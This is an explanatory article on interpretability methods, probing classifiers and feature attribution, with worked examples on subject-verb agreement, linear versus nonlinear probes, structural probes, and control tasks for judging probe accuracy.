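# Probing and feature attribution: what they can and cannot show about how a neural network works

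## What structural analysis is, and the three claims it is used to support

Structural analysis is the study of a trained neural network through the values it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Structural analysis is needed because engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

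Two of the most common methods are probing and feature attribution. In probing, a researcher trains a small separate classifier to use the network's internal values to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. In feature attribution, the researcher computes a score for each part of the input, or for each internal unit, meant to represent how much it contributed to an output. Researchers cite both kinds of result to support claims about how a network works, but the claims often go further than the results justify. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in which researchers measure a correlation and report it in the language of cause and effect.

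### Layers, activations and sites

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, and only the intermediate results differ from one input to the next. An activation is the vector (the ordered list of numbers) that the network computes at one layer and position for a given input.

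Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. From then on it keeps one vector per token, and every layer updates all of them. Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

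$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the set of all vectors after layer $\ell$. The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads computes, for every position, a set of weights over the positions in the text, then adds a mixture of the information at those positions using these weights. The MLP step is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Both steps add to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the final vector at a position into probabilities for a word.

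*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies." The verb has to agree with its subject, "boy", and not with the nearer noun, "keys". When the verb is hidden and a model has to fill the gap, the model succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". The MLP step uses only information at its own position, so only attention can carry the subject's number to the verb's position. Much of structural analysis involves looking for the routes that such information takes through a model.

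Lasri and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 Google model that much of the older literature relies on. The version they used has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. The ten words of the example therefore produce 120 vectors, or 92,160 numbers, counting only the output of each layer. With so many numbers, it matters to state the site, which is the exact place where a researcher reads or changes activations. A site is given by the layer, the position and the quantity there (the attention output, the MLP output or the running sum).

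Individual numbers in these vectors seldom have a clear meaning. As Barez and colleagues explain, no coordinate has a special role in the arithmetic of the residual stream, so a property may lie along any direction, meaning any unit vector in the space of activations. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction. If the dot products for singular subjects mostly fall on one side of some threshold and those for plural subjects on the other, the direction separates the two.

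To read an activation, a researcher runs the model on an input and copies the vector at the chosen site without altering the run. To change an activation, the researcher replaces the vector at that site, lets the later layers compute from the new one, and compares the output with that of the unaltered run. The new vector may be the old one minus its component along a direction, or it may be copied from a run on another sentence, which is called activation patching. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that researchers can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly, with and without the change, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

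### Structural and behavioural methods

Researchers usually divide the field into two kinds of work. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) contrasted "behavior-based" work, in which researchers design controlled test sets and study a model's errors, with work that inspects the network itself for regions associated with particular kinds of linguistic decision. Vig and colleagues, crediting Tenney and colleagues, adopted this distinction and divided analysis methods into structural and behavioural.

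*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) traces behavioural studies to psycholinguistics and probing to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain activity to identify the stimulus a person received. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, a way of finding the main directions of variation in data, to the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* says the first probing studies may have been in 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The method had no settled name for some years, and *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists "auxiliary prediction tasks" and "diagnostic classifiers" beside "probing tasks".

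Researchers have also used subject-verb agreement as a behavioural test. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) contains items such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", and a model passes an item only if it gives the right verb form the higher probability in both the singular and the plural version. A model can't pass by copying the number of the nearest noun, but passing doesn't show which of the better strategies it uses.

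*Causal abstractions of neural networks* (Potts, 2021) illustrates the problem with two programs that label written numerals as even or odd. The first is a lookup table with five entries ("four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three") that answers "odd" for everything else. The second uses only the last word, labels the digits one to nine correctly, and also answers "odd" for everything else. Both programs are perfect on the five listed numerals, but the table gets "twenty two" wrong and the last-word rule gets "sixteen" wrong. A tester would find these errors only by thinking to try those inputs, whereas reading the programs would reveal both flaws immediately.

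Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that a probe can miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern does not show how the network uses it. They therefore urged researchers to combine structural and behavioural studies. Vig and colleagues did so by changing internal components and measuring the effect on the output, and called this a structural-behavioural analysis.

Sources disagree about whether feature attribution is a structural or a behavioural method. Vig and colleagues class probing as structural but saliency methods, which score the words of the input, as behavioural, because saliency methods typically ignore the model's internal structure. They add that one can in principle compute the same scores for internal representations. *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (2021) also groups attribution with behavioural studies, and includes scores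 for neurons in that group. Two Stanford teachers, Potts in *Analysis methods in NLP* and Huang (2025) in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, list feature attribution among the structural methods.

The disagreement is mostly about how people use the scores. A score for the word "boy" describes how the output depends on the input, and a researcher could get one kind of score without looking inside the model, by deleting words and rerunning it. Attribution counts as structural when it scores internal units, or when someone treats the scores as a description of how the model computes its output, which requires more evidence than the scores alone.

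### Three claims about one verb

Suppose a model fills the gap in the boy sentence with "goes", and a researcher concludes that it "encodes" the number of the subject. Researchers use that word in different ways. Huang contrasts concepts that a model encodes with concepts that it uses. Joshi and colleagues reserve "encodes" for cases where the model does use the information. Early probing work was also imprecise. Belinkov finds that it took good probe performance as a sign of the "quality" of representations or the "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms, and sometimes as a sign of how the model does its original task. It is better to avoid the word "encodes" and separate three claims that it can stand for.

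The weakest is that the subject's number is decodable at a site, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations there. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, with $h$ for the activation, $c$ for the property and $\mathcal{G}$ for the permitted class of probes, the claim is that

$$\exists\, g \in \mathcal{G}: \; P\big(g(h) = c\big) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

The evidence needed for this claim is the probe's accuracy on sentences outside its training set, compared with suitable controls. Collecting it doesn't require changing the model's computation. How interesting the result is depends heavily on the site. Decoding the subject's number at "boy" is nearly trivial, because the word itself is singular and a probe could simply learn a list of nouns. At the gap where the verb belongs, the starting vector contains nothing about the subject, so if a probe succeeds there,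 attention must have brought in the number or something correlated with it.

It is a stronger claim that the model uses the information. This means that removing or changing the subject's number at the site alters the output in the way its content predicts. Turn singular into plural at "boy", and "go" should gain probability at the expense of "goes". The proviso about content matters, because almost any large disturbance will spoil a prediction. Overwriting the activation with noise may well make "goes" less likely, but if "go" becomes less likely too, the experiment has revealed nothing about number. The evidence has to come from an intervention, which Joshi and colleagues write as

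$$p\big(y \mid do(h_{\parallel c} := \tilde{h})\big) \neq p(y)$$

where $y$ is the output, $h_{\parallel c}$ is the part of the activation aligned with the property, and $do$ marks a value that the experimenter sets instead of merely observing.

A probe could decode number at "boy" even if the model doesn't use that information to choose the verb's form. The model might store it for a later pronoun, "he" or "they", and take the verb's number from "holds", which is also singular. The probe would succeed just as well in that model as in one where the verb depends directly on "boy". This possibility has empirical support in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026), which reports that some of the features the small model Pythia-70m marks on plural nouns have no effect on the verb.

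Lasri and colleagues argue that a model can only use a property that is extractable from its representations, because later processing cannot restore lost information. But the argument is about whether any decoder, linear or not, could extract the property from all the activations that feed the output. If a linear probe fails at one site, the model may still use the property in a nonlinear form or draw on it from another site.

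The strongest claim concerns mechanism, the steps by which the model's components turn the input into the output. For the boy sentence one can imagine at least three accounts:

- An attention head at the gap puts most of its weight on "boy" and copies its number, and a later MLP step raises the probability of "goes".
- The number passes first from "boy" to "that", and from there to the gap.
- The model ignores "boy" and takes the number from "holds".

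Under all three accounts, the model outputs "goes". Changing the number at "boy" in an early layer would change the output under the first two accounts but not the third, provided the model does not also work out the number of "holds" from "boy". Separating the first two requires interventions at several sites, such as changing the activation at "that" in a middle layer while leaving "boy" alone. Behavioural tests also help. In "The boy that held the keys", "held" does not mark number, so a model that relied only on the inner verb would have no basis for choosing between "goes" and "go".

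Even a successful set of interventions may be consistent with more than one mechanism. Joshi and colleagues stress that if altering one set of components flips a behaviour, altering another set might flip it too, since networks can contain redundant pathways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) states that a finite series of interventions can certify a claim about mechanism only if there is a positive "information distance" between the actual mechanism and every mechanism that would make the claim false. This means the permitted experiments must be able to distinguish the actual mechanism from even the closest of those alternatives.

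Joshi and colleagues place such questions on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Decodability is on the lowest rung and use is on the middle one. Mechanism fits the top rung less neatly, because a counterfactual in Pearl's sense concerns what would have happened on one particular input, whereas an account of the steps should hold across many. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) offers a finer, six-level scale, and its last level fits better because it requires the account to predict "internal and behavioral counterfactuals it was not fitted to". For agreement, the account would have to predict how the model responds to changes and sentences that were not used to build the account.

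Attribution scores are hard to place among the three claims because a score is assigned to a word or a unit, not to a property. A large score on "boy" for the output "goes" could mean that the model responds to the noun's number, or that it responds to the noun's meaning, since boys plausibly go to the movies. Scoring the difference between "goes" and "go" helps distinguish these explanations because the two forms share a meaning. Even then, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, the score measures either how sensitive the output is near one input or how much the word or unit contributes relative to a comparison the analyst chose. Neither measurement shows how the number of "boy" reached the verb.

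## Training a probe

Whether a property is decodable at a site depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. Belinkov keeps these apart with some notation. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. It comes from training on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$, and $\mathrm{PERF}(f, \mathcal{D}_O)$ measures how well it does its own task. The activation at layer $\ell$ is $f_\ell(x)$. The probe is a second function,

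$$g: f_\ell(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

which predicts a property $z$. The researcher trains and tests it on a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P = \{(x^{(i)}, z^{(i)})\}$, which pairs inputs with values of the property, and reports $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, usually an accuracy.

For the boy sentence, $f$ is BERT, and its performance is how often it fills gaps correctly. The probe's performance is how often it gets the subject's number right. One can improve without the other, and Belinkov mentions reports of a mismatch. The probe's score has four arguments because each can change the result. With the same model, a different probe or set of sentences will usually give a different accuracy.

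### From a property to a set of activations

A probing study starts with a property and labels for it. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks, including one to predict whether the main clause's subject is singular or plural. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and labeled them with an automatic parser. One author checked 200 test sentences per task and found that 88% of the singular/plural labels were correct. A probe that always gave the correct answer would score about 88%, and one that scores higher must be reproducing some of the parser's errors. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would score about 50%.

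Some properties need a definition before anyone can label examples of them. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) restricted "truth" to the factuality of simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", excluding answers to questions and insincere opinions.

A label can also be a number that the network would hold if a hypothesis about its computation were true. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, on arithmetic such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )". After reading "three", a network that solves the inner bracket first should hold 8, with the 10 stored for later, while one that keeps a running total should hold 2. They trained probes to predict the intermediate values under each hypothesis, and the results favoured a strategy like the running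 total.

The researcher next chooses where in the model to probe. Marks and Tegmark did this with activation patching on LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. They swapped activations between a prompt ending in a true statement and one ending in a false statement, and looked for places where the swap changed whether the model labeled the statement true or false. One group of these places was at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it. They probed at the punctuation mark because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by word, so that all statements ending in "China" were together whether or not they were true. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the researcher must also decide how to represent the word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used the first piece, while other researchers average all of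 them.

The researcher then runs the model on every input and saves the vectors at the site. The activations stay frozen because fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights, not the model's. If training also changed the model, it could add the property to the activations, and the probe would then detect something its own training had put there. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Early layers of the image model Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image, so a single probe could take up gigabytes. To reduce the size, they fitted probes on a fixed random subset of the numbers.

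### Splitting the data

A probe needs separate data for training and testing, and a random split is often not enough. If "boy" occurs as a subject in both sets, a probe that reads the activation at "boy" can answer correctly at test time by memorising that this word is singular, without learning anything that singular nouns share. Conneau and colleagues therefore put each target word in only one part of their data, which had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

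This does not remove every shortcut. Nouns in a sentence tend to share their grammatical number, and in 75.9% of the test sentences the subject had the same number as most of the nouns. A simple classifier whose only input was which words a sentence contained predicted subject number with 68.9% accuracy, although none of the test subjects had appeared as subjects in its training data.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) ran into a related problem in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* when they trained a classifier to tell whether a given word occurred in a sentence. When they chose the negative examples at random, the classifier tended to memorise which words usually had "yes" as the correct answer. They fixed this by drawing each negative example from words that were positive examples for other sentences.

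Topics can leak in the same way as words. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 80% of a dataset and tested every probe on the remaining 20% and on whole datasets about other subjects. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which a probe that had learned only facts about numbers could not have done.

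### Three kinds of probe

The most common probe is a linear classifier with a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. For an activation $h$,

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ one constant per class. For singular and plural at one site in BERT, that is 1,538 numbers to learn. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so there are no poor local solutions for the fitting to get stuck in. The result is also easy to interpret geometrically. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, proved that a linear classifier gives each class a single convex region of the space, so high accuracy means that members of a class lie together in one such region. With two classes,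 softmax regression is the same as logistic regression.

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations in each class, subtracts one mean from the other, and uses the result as the direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(h) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top (h - \bar{h})\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean of the training activations, and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. Scores above zero count as the positive class. Marks and Tegmark argue that the difference between the class means can come closer than logistic regression to the direction in which the model represents a property. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that isn't perpendicular to the first. If the other feature varies independently of truth, it averages out of the difference between the means. Logistic regression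 tilts its direction to reduce interference from the other feature, which helps it classify but moves it away from the direction for truth.

To get a better classifier as well, they classify with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ instead of $\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. This is Fisher's linear discriminant from 1936. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the two directions as ends of one family, in which weak regularisation gives Fisher's direction and strong regularisation gives the difference of means. The choice between them also matters for causal tests.

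The third kind puts a hidden layer between the activation and the answer. Aduah and Meyer use

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

with 50 hidden units, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On BERT's 768 numbers with two classes, this has 38,552 weights, about 25 times as many as the linear probe. The reason to accept the extra weights is that a model may store a property in a form no linear probe can recover. Conneau and colleagues made their training sets large partly so that they could train probes of this kind.

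### A worked example

Take six invented activations with two coordinates each. Three come from sentences with singular subjects, (3, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 3), and three from sentences with plural subjects, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The singular mean is (4, 3) and the plural mean is (1, 1), so

$$\theta = (4, 3) - (1, 1) = (3, 2)$$

The mean of all six is (2.5, 2). The score of a new activation $(h_1, h_2)$ is therefore $3(h_1 - 2.5) + 2(h_2 - 2)$, or $3h_1 + 2h_2 - 11.5$, and the probe answers "singular" when this is positive. It gets all six training items right. What counts is how it does on four new ones:

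| Test activation | True number | Difference of means | With covariance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | singular | 2.5 | 5 |
| (3, 1) | singular | −0.5 (wrong) | 1 |
| (1, 2) | plural | −4.5 | −6 |
| (0, 3) | plural | −5.5 | −9 |

The difference of means classifies 3 of the 4 held-out points correctly, or 75%. Within each class of the training data, the two coordinates tend to rise together, and multiplying $\theta$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for this. For the six training points, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ is (4, 1). The resulting score, $4h_1 + h_2 - 12$, classifies all four held-out points correctly.

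The directions (3, 2) and (4, 1) are only about 20 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.94. In a real model the gap can be far larger. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three linear methods on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would follow its system prompt or a conflicting user request. All three separated the two outcomes cleanly, yet the difference-of-means direction had an average absolute cosine of only 0.022 with its corrected version and 0.069 with the logistic regression direction. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.012. High accuracy therefore does not show that a probe has found the one direction that carries a property.

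### When a linear probe fails

Now suppose the first coordinate is 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the second coordinate is the same for the verb. We want to probe for whether the subject and verb agree.

| Sentence | Activation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The boy goes | (0, 0) | yes |
| The boys go | (1, 1) | yes |
| The boy go | (0, 1) | no |
| The boys goes | (1, 0) | no |

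This arrangement is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". A linear probe computes $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b$, which must be positive on the two mismatches and negative on the other two sentences to classify all four correctly. Adding the conditions for the mismatches gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding those for the agreeing sentences gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. No weights satisfy both, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four sentences correctly. The difference of means does even worse, because both classes have the mean (½, ½) and the difference is zero.

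Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. Let

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

and take $u_1 - 2u_2$ as the score. It is 0 for both agreeing sentences and 1 for both mismatches, so a threshold of ½ classifies all four correctly.

The activations fully determine agreement, but a linear probe still fails to predict it. Early probing researchers sometimes concluded from a probe's failure that the property was absent. Adi and colleagues assumed that a property is not encoded in a vector if no classifier can predict it from that vector, though they added "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". In practice, a researcher tries only one or a few kinds of classifier, so a failure rules out only what those kinds could have found with the available data.

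But the small nonlinear probe's accuracy does not show that the model ever compared the number of the subject with the number of the verb. The activations held both, and the probe did the comparison. Hupkes and colleagues preferred linear probes because a more complex one may infer features that the network itself does not use. A flexible probe can also memorise its training data, so researchers compare its accuracy with that on a control task.

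### Fitting the probe and reporting its accuracy

Accuracy on the training data is almost no evidence that a probe has found a real pattern. In a space of 768 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 769 points unless the points happen to line up in some special way. Researchers therefore use the validation data to decide when to stop training and how strongly to penalise large weights, and keep the test data for the final score. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), for example, computes its difference of means on the training data alone and selects its trained probes by their validation performance.

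A single run also does not show how much the result depends on the sample. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports difference-of-means probes from 100 runs, each normally fitted to a different random set of 1,600 sentences. Probes with a hidden layer can also reach different solutions from different starting weights, because the fitting problem is no longer convex.

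Most studies repeat the procedure at every layer and plot the accuracies. Alain and Bengio did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier, using the 1,000 ImageNet object categories as labels. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers, 62% after the eleventh and 31% after the last. The error fell even though later layers cannot restore lost information. Formally, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$, where $I$ measures how much information two variables share. The pixels already contained everything needed to name the object, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use. A rising accuracy curve therefore shows that the property is becoming easier for this kind of probe to extract, while the amount of information stays the same or falls.

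How a probe's accuracy changes across layers depends on the property being probed. Aduah and Meyer probed seven language models in six African languages. Accuracy for parts of speech was low in early layers, rose through the middle, peaked in deeper layers and dipped slightly at the end. Accuracy for the topic of a news article was roughly level across layers, except in Luganda, where it varied a great deal. Researchers who report only the best layer should choose it using validation data, because the highest of many noisy test scores is too high on average.

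### The structural probe

Classifiers suit properties with a few possible values, but a sentence's grammatical structure is a tree. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to the word that governs it, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

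Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's word vectors contain these distances. Their probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms each vector, and the predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between the transformed vectors:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

They fitted $B$ to bring these predictions as close as possible to the true distances $d_T$ over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

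$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|$$

The factor $1/|s|^2$, where $|s|$ is the length of the sentence, stops long sentences from dominating. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason it can work. If the root is at the origin and every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

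They turned the predicted distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every word with the smallest total distance. They tested the probe on newspaper sentences with hand-corrected trees, using vectors from BERT and from ELMo, a slightly older recurrent model.

| Source of the distances | Links correct | Correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
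| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on those vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The comparison with the untrained layer is the most informative because that layer mixes information between words just as ELMo does but has learned nothing about language. Trained models scored 17 to 23 points higher. Letting $B$ map the vectors into more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024. A second probe of the same kind predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector, and with BERT-large it identified the root in about 90% of sentences.

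Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to recover trees more accurately from the same vectors, but they wanted to test a narrower hypothesis, that one linear transformation makes the distances between all pairs of words match their distances in the tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that even a parser with the same parameters but a different training objective got more links right than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, though the probe did better on a second metric. The probe's percentages are therefore not an upper limit on the syntax one can extract. The distances also don't give the type or direction of each link, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out.

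### Origins and recent uses

The two probing studies from 2015 used static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. Köhn predicted parts of speech, case, gender and other features from these vectors in seven languages. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, by Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, used regression to recover facts such as a country's population. The next year, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight probed the hidden states of a translation system for syntax, and Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probes" for their classifiers on image models. Adi and colleagues tested sentence vectors for length, word content and word order. Hupkes and colleagues called their probes "diagnostic classifiers". Conneau and colleagues released their ten tasks as a public benchmark in 2018.

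The procedure has changed little since, but researchers now apply it on a larger scale. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted linear probes for 12 properties, from word frequency to types of named entity, at every layer of two Pythia models. Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved during training, and the study used 19 of them. Probe performance usually rose throughout training, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated this rise as a record of when the model learned each property.

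## Comparing a probe's accuracy with controls

Whether a probe's accuracy is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov illustrates this with a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8%. On Conneau and colleagues' subject-number task, that score would be nearly perfect, because only about 88% of the labels are correct. It would be a poor score in part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Zhang and Bowman (2018) report in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that a table of each word's most common tag, which uses no network, scores 89.9% on newspaper text.

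### Majority classes, word vectors and random weights

The simplest check is to compare the probe's accuracy with the score from always guessing the most common label. When one label is much more common than the others, a probe can score well without learning much. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained linear probes on OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The probes scored 89.6% on parts of speech and 81.2% on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. But always guessing the most common label would score 12.6% on parts of speech and 78.3% on coreference, so the coreference probe had learned very little.

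For many properties, a probe can get most answers right from the word alone. "Boy", for example, is almost always a noun. The surrounding words matter for "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love films". Researchers therefore also train a probe on static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. If a probe on the network's activations does no better, there is no evidence that the network has added information about the property from the surrounding words.

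Beating static vectors still doesn't show that the network learned anything in training. Like the untrained layer in Hewitt and Manning's comparison, a network with random weights mixes information between words, and a probe with enough examples may work out the tags from that mixture. Zhang and Bowman tested this on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They trained some on language modelling, translation and other tasks, and left others at their random starting weights. They then fitted a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to each network, using either all the labelled sentences or 1% of them.

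| Source of the tag | All probe data | 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word, no network | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Probe on random word vectors | 90.2% | 79.1% |
| Probe on untrained LSTM, layer 1 | 93.7% | 74.5% |
| Probe on trained language model, layer 1 | 96.7% | 94.8% |

The trained model leads the untrained one by only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but by 20 points when it is trained on 1% of the data, where the untrained network also falls below the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a word some positions away from the one whose activation the probe was given. Probes on the untrained networks did better at this than probes on any trained network. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore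 can't come from their activations containing more information about the neighbouring words.

A researcher can also compare a probe's accuracy with an estimate of the highest achievable accuracy. Belinkov mentions using human performance, the best published result, or the accuracy of a model trained to predict the property directly from the input instead of from frozen activations.

### Random labels for each word

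In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network's activations and changed the labels, whereas using a network with random weights changes the activations. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often so that the overall frequencies stayed similar. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "boy" might always be an adverb and "goes" a preposition.

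These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only get them right by memorising the tag for each word separately. Words that never occurred in the training data are a matter of chance. The highest achievable score is therefore roughly the share of test words that the probe saw in training. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

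Hewitt and Liang applied this to the first layer of ELMo, using newspaper text:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but a hidden layer of 1,000 units adds more than 20 points on the random tags. The larger probes could therefore have memorised the real tags too, although this does not prove that they did. Their extra 0.1 point on the real tags is thus no evidence of a nonlinear pattern in the activations. Even the linear probe memorises a considerable amount, getting 71.2% of the random tags right.

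Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit the complexity of probes at the time, but it did not reliably increase selectivity. Using a much smaller hidden layer, training on fewer sentences, or penalising large weights by the right amount did. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than the task requires.

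They also looked at the errors. The linear probe tended to label adjectives as nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", where the distinction is subtle. The nonlinear probe did better on these, but it often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They hypothesize that it detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them itself. If so, the resulting category reflects the probe more than ELMo.

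The results were less clear for a harder task, finding the word that governs each word in the dependency tree. The control version randomly assigns each distinct word a rule that it follows in every sentence, which is to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe that scores pairs of words with a single matrix got 89.0% on the real trees and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a nonlinear probe might still be the right choice here, since the simpler one seemed unable to extract some information about the trees. Measuring selectivity doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for a more selective probe.

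### Two layers of ELMo

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity, and included in it an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Nonlinear: accuracy | Nonlinear: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
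| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 1's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than layer 2's, but layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. With the nonlinear probe, layer 2 has much higher selectivity than the untrained layer but is no more accurate, so accuracy alone might suggest that layer 2 holds nothing of interest about parts of speech.

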